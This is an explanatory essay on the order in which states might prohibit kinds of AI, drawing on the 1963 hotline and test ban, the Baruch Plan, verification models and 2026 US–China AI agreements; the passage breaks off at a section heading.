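# Lessons from nuclear and biological arms control for the order of AI prohibitions

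## The question of which prohibition comes first

Arms control is the practice by which rival states agree to limit the weapons they develop, possess or use. Popes tried to restrict the crossbow, and twentieth-century governments tried to restrict warships, poison gas, nuclear missiles and biological weapons. Researchers and some officials now ask whether states could prohibit certain kinds or uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. States could hardly prohibit all AI at once, because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than the submarine. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre judge a total ban on military AI unworkable, though they think states could ban some applications. States would therefore have to choose which applications to prohibit first.

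Sequencing is the order in which states agree on prohibitions and their supporting duties, and in which these take effect. Supporters of the consensus-first view want states to start by prohibiting what the great powers already agree to forgo, then widen the agreement. Those who hold the danger-first view would start with the most dangerous capabilities, even where the great powers do not yet agree. Both camps base their arguments on the same few episodes of nuclear and biological arms control between 1946 and 1972.

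### Kinds of agreement

Some proposed first steps would prohibit nothing. Confidence-building measures lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any capability. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as voluntary and non-binding, and includes the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The channel restrains neither country's work on AI and has no means of checking or enforcement. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is another confidence-building measure.

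A limit caps a capability without eliminating it, as the New START treaty capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. The limit usually proposed for AI is a compute threshold, which caps the amount of computation used to train a system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the parties could raise the threshold in steps as the risk fell, but that it would not stop progress, because better algorithms and data produce more capable systems with the same amount of computation.

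Much depends on what a prohibition forbids. States that banned anti-personnel mines gave up developing, producing and stockpiling them. For lasers, they banned the use of those designed to cause permanent blindness but did not ban the technology itself. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because it is easier for enemies to both follow a simple rule. Their example of a limit that failed is the early restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War, which ended after German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. A simple rule is hard to write for AI because, unlike "no gas", "no AI" would leave states arguing over what it covers.

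### Verification and its price

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside a state's territory. National technical means are a rival's own satellites, seismographs and similar instruments, which it uses to monitor the state from outside.

Arming is expensive, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power for less, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit. They find the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that meant to comply could prove it by admitting inspectors.

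They set it out in a model with two states. State B may try to arm, at a cost *k* in each period, and succeeds with probability λ. State A watches, and catches an attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the value that a deal saves the two of them, which is the most A can offer B for good behaviour, and let *G* be what B would gain by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ, below 1, discounts the next period. A deal that A monitors only from outside can hold if and only if

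δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because A detects the effort first. Better monitoring increases this side. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating, and it increases with the weapon's potency.

When outside monitoring is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But what the inspectors see would also help A if it later attacked or built up its own arms. B must therefore be open enough for A to trust it, but not so open that B can no longer trust A. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. The model implies that if inspectors learned only whether B complied, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

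Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could count the hulls. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, which civilian factories could produce quickly. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how low British stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq had a stronger reason to resist in the 1990s. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, so the inspections that could have cleared Iraq would also have endangered him.

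The trade-off affects the order of prohibitions. Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden warheads change little when a hundred are already allowed. The complete bans that Lamberth and Scharre find easiest to keep in war may therefore be the hardest to verify in peacetime. Capabilities that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods also require more intrusive inspection, so Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. AI software resembles cyber weapons much more than warships, but the large stocks of specialised chips that developers use to train it are easier to find, which is why many proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with hardware.

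Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off: a neutral monitor who reports only on compliance, better sensing from outside, and more openness in the societies themselves. A neutral monitor helps only as far as the parties trust it, and the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### The case for each order

Some people would start with the prohibitions that rivals can already agree on, because rivals seldom sign anything. They argue that even a modest agreement gives officials working contacts, some practice in keeping a bargain and a text that they can extend. Lamberth and Scharre provide some evidence for this view. They find that new arms control often builds on earlier successes. American–Soviet agreements on strategic weapons led to further agreements, and the campaign against land mines probably made the later ban on cluster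 munitions possible.

Researchers at Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, apply this reasoning to the present. In November 2026 they launched a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. New START had expired that February without a successor, and they doubt that Cold War treaty-making can work among three nuclear peers. They hope instead to use the political momentum behind worry about AI to advance nuclear risk reduction. They answer the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy by arguing that the pace that matters is that of military adoption, which is slow.

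In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A group of American and Chinese security experts has proposed further safeguards that build on this, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

Unfortunately, rivals agree most readily to give up weapons they do not want. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, remain. The Perry World House researchers note that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon on its own, but the researchers think AI's main military consequences come from how organisations use it.

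Some people would first prohibit the AI they consider most dangerous. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and control them, and until the public firmly supports doing so. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the count above 50,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand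 for adequate safety measures. The statement does not mention treaties, inspectors or which states should move first. It fits the danger-first approach because its signatories chose their target by the size of the threat, without asking what Washington and Beijing would accept.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a fuller argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft of such a treaty. They argue that less demanding measures would not reduce the gravest risk, the loss of human control over AI. They also argue that states cannot safely wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities, and once developers have trained such a system, governments must police its operation as well as the training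 of new ones.

Verification also gets harder with delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who can look for one large cluster of chips today would have to look for clusters one twenty-seventh the size in three years. Meanwhile, the chips spread, and governments may build secret facilities, which probably do not exist yet.

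The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If they are decades away, starting slowly does little harm, but if they are a few years away, it may use up the time in which a ban could still be verified. The disagreement is also political, since a small agreement might lead to a larger one or might let leaders claim that they have dealt with the problem. What leaders will accept depends on what they fear. Finke suggests that states admitted international nuclear inspectors because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. On that reading, persuading governments of the danger of AI is one way to build consensus.

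Many people combine the two orders. Scher and colleagues themselves propose to reach their agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency, because they see no political will for the full agreement today. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that locks it into second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual one. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for each country. If they are right and the two governments come to see it, the choice between the orders matters much less.

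Others reject arms control altogether. Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset the existing order. According to a National Institute for Public Policy paper (2026), which draws on Colin Gray's book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Washington keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, for fear of harming the arms control process. These arguments are about arms control in general, but if they hold, they count against an AI treaty whichever prohibition comes first.

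### Four episodes and the nuclear analogy

| Date | Episode | Kind of step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan | Proposed international control of atomic energy and a ban on atomic weapons | The Soviet Union refused; no treaty |
| June 1963 | Washington–Moscow hotline | Confidence-building measure | Agreed; in service that August |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Prohibition of nuclear tests except underground | In force from October 1963 |
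| April 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Prohibition of development and possession, without inspections | In force from 1975 |

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 falls between the first row and the second. It shook the leaders on both sides and gave them their first impetus towards true nuclear arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. A Cold War agreement therefore does not by itself prove that the two sides feared the same weapon.

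Researchers on AI governance rely heavily on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. They cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is software with countless civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn what is unlikely to work, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that statesmen once took such ideas seriously. This reply is persuasive, but Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without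 examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some of the analogy's sharper critics.

Hatz also notes two limits on any lesson about order. The first is the lack of counterfactuals, since nobody can rerun 1946 with a more modest opening proposal. The second is what researchers call the n=1 problem, the weakness of a conclusion that rests on a single instance. Four episodes are scarcely better than one for estimating a success rate. People remember these four because they were important, so they are a poor sample of everything diplomats have tried. They are also not independent, since the same two leaders concluded both 1963 agreements within seven weeks. And there is no list of the prohibitions that governments considered but never proposed.

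A handful of cases can still show how one thing leads to another. Coe and Vaynman look for pairs of negotiations in which one circumstance changed and most others stayed the same. American and Soviet talks on freezing strategic arms failed in 1964, but similar talks, known as SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. In the early 1980s the two sides could not agree to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers escaped detection by satellite. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then found that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, once American officials had devised narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Mikhail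 Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow between the two rounds, and the new leadership took its generals' objections to inspection less seriously.

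## Starting with what rivals already accept: the 1963 hotline and test ban

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the White House and the Kremlin had no direct line to each other. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter offering a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit it in pieces, so the full text took about twelve hours to reach Washington. Before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with harsher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two was the real Soviet position. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded cables to a telegraph company's messenger, who came by bicycle. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on the radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomatic channels.

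On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. It was a teleprinter line, not the popularly imagined red telephone. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side typed in its own language, so translators worked from an exact text and nobody had to improvise an answer aloud.

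The two governments promised only to keep their ends of the hotline working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to their heads of government. Neither promised to use the line, reply, give warnings or tell the truth, and neither gave up any weapons. The agreement needed no inspectors because either side could check the line by sending a test message.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going only to investigate.

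### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks began before the hotline talks and were much harder. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll scattered radioactive fallout over Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to demand an end to testing. In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations for a comprehensive ban, which would cover tests everywhere, and they suspended their own tests while they talked.

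Verification was difficult only for underground tests. Aircraft could collect debris thousands of kilometres from an atmospheric explosion, and underwater microphones could detect an explosion at sea. Rock traps the debris of an underground test, so only seismographs worked from a distance. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake shears it along a fault, so the two produce different waves. For small, distant events, background noise often hid the difference.

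In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs thought about 180 monitoring stations could detect all but the smallest explosions. American scientists then analysed new underground tests and found the signals weaker than expected. They also calculated that a state could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavity. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed.

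To find out whether a doubtful tremor was a nuclear test, inspectors would have to visit the site, search for signs of an explosion and perhaps drill for radioactive material. Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would also be spies, an early case of the transparency–security trade-off. Khrushchev still offered up to three on-site inspections a year in December 1962, apparently believing that American negotiators had hinted that this would be enough. The United States had once wanted as many as twenty and came down to seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings.

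A made-up example shows why a government could reasonably haggle over the difference between three and seven inspections, and why better instruments could have replaced some of the access that Moscow refused. Suppose that seismographs record fifty unexplained tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit. With three visits, they have about a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the tests. With seven, the chance is about 55 per cent. If better seismographs explain half of the tremors, leaving twenty-five with the same five tests among them, three visits give a chance of about 50 per cent. Real inspectors would have chosen more cleverly than at random.

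Daley notes that, besides the number of inspections, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never resolved these differences. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permitted underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. The parties had left underground tests out of the ban because those needed intrusive inspection, and they could check the rest by national technical means.

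The consensus behind the test ban was new, though the treaty looks like an example of starting with what rivals already accept. President Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the Americans and British had offered a treaty close to the final one in August 1962. Moscow rejected both, objecting in 1962 that a partial ban would make underground testing legitimate. Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1963, after the missile crisis and during an open quarrel with China, and negotiators in Moscow then needed less than two weeks. What the great powers accept can therefore change within a year, and in this case it helped that a draft was ready.

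### Whether the small step led to larger ones

Supporters of the consensus-first view can point to later treaties. In 1967 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most other states renounced nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Some later agreements were directly linked to those of 1963. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cites the pledge, made in the test ban, to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline.

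The record on nuclear testing itself is much worse. After 1963, the United States carried out roughly 680 more tests and the Soviet Union roughly 490, about two-thirds of each country's total. Kennedy had promised the Senate and his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support for the treaty. The superpowers did not agree to limit the size of underground tests until 1974, when they set a ceiling of 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That agreement did not enter into force until 1990.

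France and China refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China, which called the treaty a fraud, exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. The states that first accepted the ban had already learned the most from the kinds of tests it prohibited, while France and China still needed them.

The comprehensive ban took another 33 years to write. Governments opened it for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. An earlier attempt to ban underground tests also failed. In 1991, a large group of parties to the 1963 treaty met to extend it to those tests, but each of the three states that wrote the treaty could veto any amendment, and the United States and Britain opposed this one.

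Critics also argue that the partial ban weakened the pressure for a full one. Fallout had made the arms race a concrete worry for ordinary people, who feared it in their children's milk. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, the protest movement shrank, while the weapons laboratories continued their work. The timing is consistent with the critics' argument, but the movement might have faded anyway, as fear of war eased after the Cuban missile crisis and American campaigners turned to Vietnam.

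Defenders of the partial ban reply that a comprehensive ban was impossible in 1963. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections, and the Senate might well have rejected a treaty with only seven inspections. In May 1963, 34 senators had called for a partial ban without inspections, which is a fair indication of what was politically possible. On this view, the alternative was no treaty and more fallout. That seems right for the summer of 1963, but it is less certain for the years that followed, when the governments might have felt more pressure to settle the inspection question if their tests had still been contaminating the air.

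The 1963 agreements may not have caused the later treaties. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that fear could have led separately to the hotline, the test ban and some of the later agreements. The hotline is very unlikely to have produced the test ban, since the test-ban talks were nearly five years old when the hotline was agreed. China's first bomb, and the fear that West Germany would want one, gave Washington and Moscow other reasons for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1972 missile agreement had to wait for satellites. If goodwill from the test ban had been the main cause, the failed talks of 1964 should have had a better chance than later ones, because the goodwill was still fresh.

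The hotline and the treaty probably helped in smaller ways, by giving officials experience of dealing with one another and showing sceptics at home that Moscow could keep a bargain. But there is little sign that this progress could help the parties overcome an obstacle such as inspection. Where they later overcame it, they did so because instruments improved or interests changed.

### The American and Chinese steps of 2026

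The United States and China now have something that resembles the hotline. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan recounts that American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, and each government then published its own list of what the leaders had agreed on.

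The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House fact sheet has the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration prefers this name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superintelligence that campaigners want to prohibit. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not use it.

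The two matching lists thus record the dialogue and the channel, but they are much less detailed than the memorandum of June 1963, which specified even the route of the cable. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had still not stated publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese list also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so in September the memorandum was still only planned. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

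The US-China AI dialogue appears to have met once. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry describing a first exchange during trade consultations in the United States, before the Washington summit. Bessent had announced that a November dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the Chinese account of that meeting, mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no working channel. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met separately.

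The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting rests on the word of one official, Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. One covers "any military decisions", while the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first is much broader, since an army makes thousands of decisions that fall short of launching a major operation. Xinhua's account says that Xi wants AI to remain always under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted nine days after the meeting in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge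 of military AI* (2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, a different American president has extended the Biden–Xi principle of 2024 from nuclear weapons to all major military operations, which is how supporters of the consensus-first view expect agreement to grow. But the wider version is vaguer. "Involved" could mean an officer who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a few seconds, and a rival cannot tell the two apart by satellite. It is also unclear whether either government has given up anything it wanted to do.

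Good relations on this subject have not spread far either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In June 1963, the hotline accompanied negotiations on a prohibition, the test ban, which diplomats had been drafting for years. The Chinese list of September 2026 includes no such negotiation on AI.

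### Autonomous weapons and the cost of waiting

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, decided in 2013 to begin discussing these weapons. A group of government experts first met in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the rest. Governments in Geneva did not decide to begin drafting rules until November 2026, after 13 years of talks. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

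In 2013 diplomats could have written rules for systems that were mostly still being designed. Armed forces have recently used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East, as Lonergan mentions. Diplomats must now write rules for systems that armies are buying and have come to value, and states are least willing to give up weapons of that kind.

Supporters of the consensus-first view could fairly object that the Geneva talks did not follow their advice. The diplomats there took on a very broad class of weapons and needed everyone's consent to proceed. Supporters would have picked something narrow that the major powers were ready to accept and built on it. There is a precedent in the same convention, whose parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them.

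The states that wanted a binding treaty could also have negotiated one on their own, as the opponents of land mines did in the 1990s. They would probably have agreed on a text years ago, but the United States and Russia, given their positions in Geneva, would probably not have signed it, as they stayed out of the land-mine treaty.

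## Starting with the greatest danger: the Baruch Plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan is the main historical example of starting with the greatest danger. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy the bombs first. Both governments said they wanted to prohibit atomic bombs, but they never agreed on the order of the steps. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

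### An authority to own the dangerous plants

In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, drafted a plan for the Secretary of State, James Byrnes. Countries would first share basic research, then admit United Nations inspectors and gradually exchange information about their ore and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

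The following month the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans insisted that the commission proceed by stages, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for Congress (Wu, 1972). The Soviets agreed, mainly in exchange for a close link between the commission and the Security Council, where they had a veto.

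A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department then worked out the American position. Its technical consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, relied heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the view that inspection alone would not work. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. If only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess at it. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants thought a state that seized a plant would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, giving the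 others time to act.

States could still have run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have mixed with another isotope to make it useless for weapons. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work reliably.

The consultants did not want to write about stages because, Wu reports, they thought it bad tactics to build distrust of other nations into the plan. Acheson's committee insisted that they do so. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The consultants added a section on stages but set no date for the end of American bomb-making, and Acheson's covering letter left that decision to the government.

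### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher by adding that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and that punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure". He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

Zaidi and Dafoe add a third element, an early survey of Soviet resources that would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calls for a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, and Acheson's consultants had already described such a survey as an essential first step. The Americans also stood to lose something, because they were secretly trying to buy up the best uranium ore, but they would have kept their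 bombs during the survey.

Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules.

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would then organise the exchange of scientific information and another would ensure that states kept the agreement, both under the Security Council and subject to its veto. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, calls this "a reversal in order"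 of the Baruch Plan.

The table compares the plans. Its three stages for the Baruch Plan follow the order of Baruch's speech, because he left the exact stages to the treaty. The last column is an inference from the terms of each plan.

| Plan and stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side learns | Who can still walk away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bush 1:** share basic science | Some scientific secrecy | Some scientific secrecy | The other's basic research | Both, at little cost |
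| **Bush 2:** inspect, and exchange information on ore and plants | Secrecy about its plants and finally its practical know-how | Secrecy about its ore and plants | US: how far Soviet work has got. USSR: how the Americans make bomb material | The US, with its bombs. The USSR, with new know-how, but the US now knows its sites |
| **Bush 3:** convert the bombs | Its bombs | No weapons, as it has none | USSR: whether the US has disarmed | Both, though the US could rearm faster |
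| **Baruch, early:** adopt a charter and survey the ore | Secrecy about its ore, and some technical information | Secrecy about its ore, and control over who enters its territory | US: the extent of Soviet uranium. USSR: little about bombs | The US, still making bombs. The USSR, but it cannot take back what the surveyors saw |
| **Baruch, middle:** the Authority takes over dangerous plants | Control of its plants, step by step | Its own bomb programme | Each other's facilities, through the Authority | The US, with its bombs. The USSR, at the risk of punishment |
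| **Baruch, final:** control is working | Bomb-making, its existing bombs and its remaining know-how | No weapons, as it has none | Whether the US has disarmed | Either, by seizing a plant, with perhaps a year's warning to the others |
| **Gromyko, first:** ban the bombs and destroy them in three months | All its bombs | The right to build bombs | US: almost nothing about Soviet work. USSR: that the US says it has disarmed | The USSR, in secret. The US, by rebuilding |
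| **Gromyko, later:** exchange information and set up control | More scientific secrecy | Whatever access the parties agree on | It depends on the access | Either, protected by its veto |

An agreement in stages lasts only if, at every stage, each side would rather continue than leave with what it has gained so far. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States could have stopped after the survey, knowing more about its rival and still holding all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under the Gromyko Plan, the Soviet Union could have watched the Americans disarm and then refused inspection. Wu notes that the Soviets conceded there was no guarantee of a second agreement on control.

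Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made the Soviet case more clearly than Soviet diplomats did. He argued that Moscow held two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet Washington was asking Russia to show "her only two cards" and would decide afterwards whether to go on with the game. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

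The Americans had a reasonable answer. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. But neither Truman nor Baruch said what would count as being sure. The commission's majority agreed only that states should eliminate the bombs once the safeguards protected everyone. In the second year of talks, the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The Americans wanted to control the nuclear fuel from dismantled bombs, and the Soviets refused to discuss control separately from destroying the weapons.

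### The vote and the reasons for failure

The Atomic Energy Commission approved the report on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), confirms that the vote took place in the commission, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council in one passage. Gromyko objected, among other things, that a decision to prohibit the weapons "should be the first step". The abstentions did not block the report, which went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, and the commission reported a deadlock in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

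Zaidi and Dafoe find that the plan failed for several reasons, and that removing one would probably not have saved it. One reason was the unequal stages. Another was the transparency–security trade-off, since inspectors thorough enough to satisfy Washington might also have found targets for an American attack. Many American leaders also wanted to keep the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said twenty years, although Bush and another science adviser, James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four.

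Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files that show the Soviet position changing somewhat in late 1946. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to it, and Stalin approved. A Soviet scientist had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification, so the change may have been meant mainly to improve the Soviet case in public. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb.

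The plan got further than its failure may suggest. The American government, which had a monopoly on the bomb, formally proposed that an international body own the most dangerous industry in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans can become official policy when a technology looks extraordinarily disruptive and people have lost confidence in ordinary politics. The war had done much to create those conditions, and many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned for international control.

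Support for the plan was much weaker than its official status suggested. Truman lost interest by mid-1946 as relations with Moscow worsened, and news of Soviet spies had already frightened the public that February. Baruch preferred no deal to one that required large concessions. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Supporters had joined for different reasons, including fear of the bomb, electoral advantage and the State Department's wish to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress, so they could agree to adopt the plan without being willing to make the sacrifices it required.

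Because this is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating the outcome as the main evidence and recommend looking at how officials formed beliefs and made decisions. They also had far more history to draw on for the American side than for the Soviet side, so their account of muddle in Washington is well supported, but their account of what Moscow might have accepted is less certain.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

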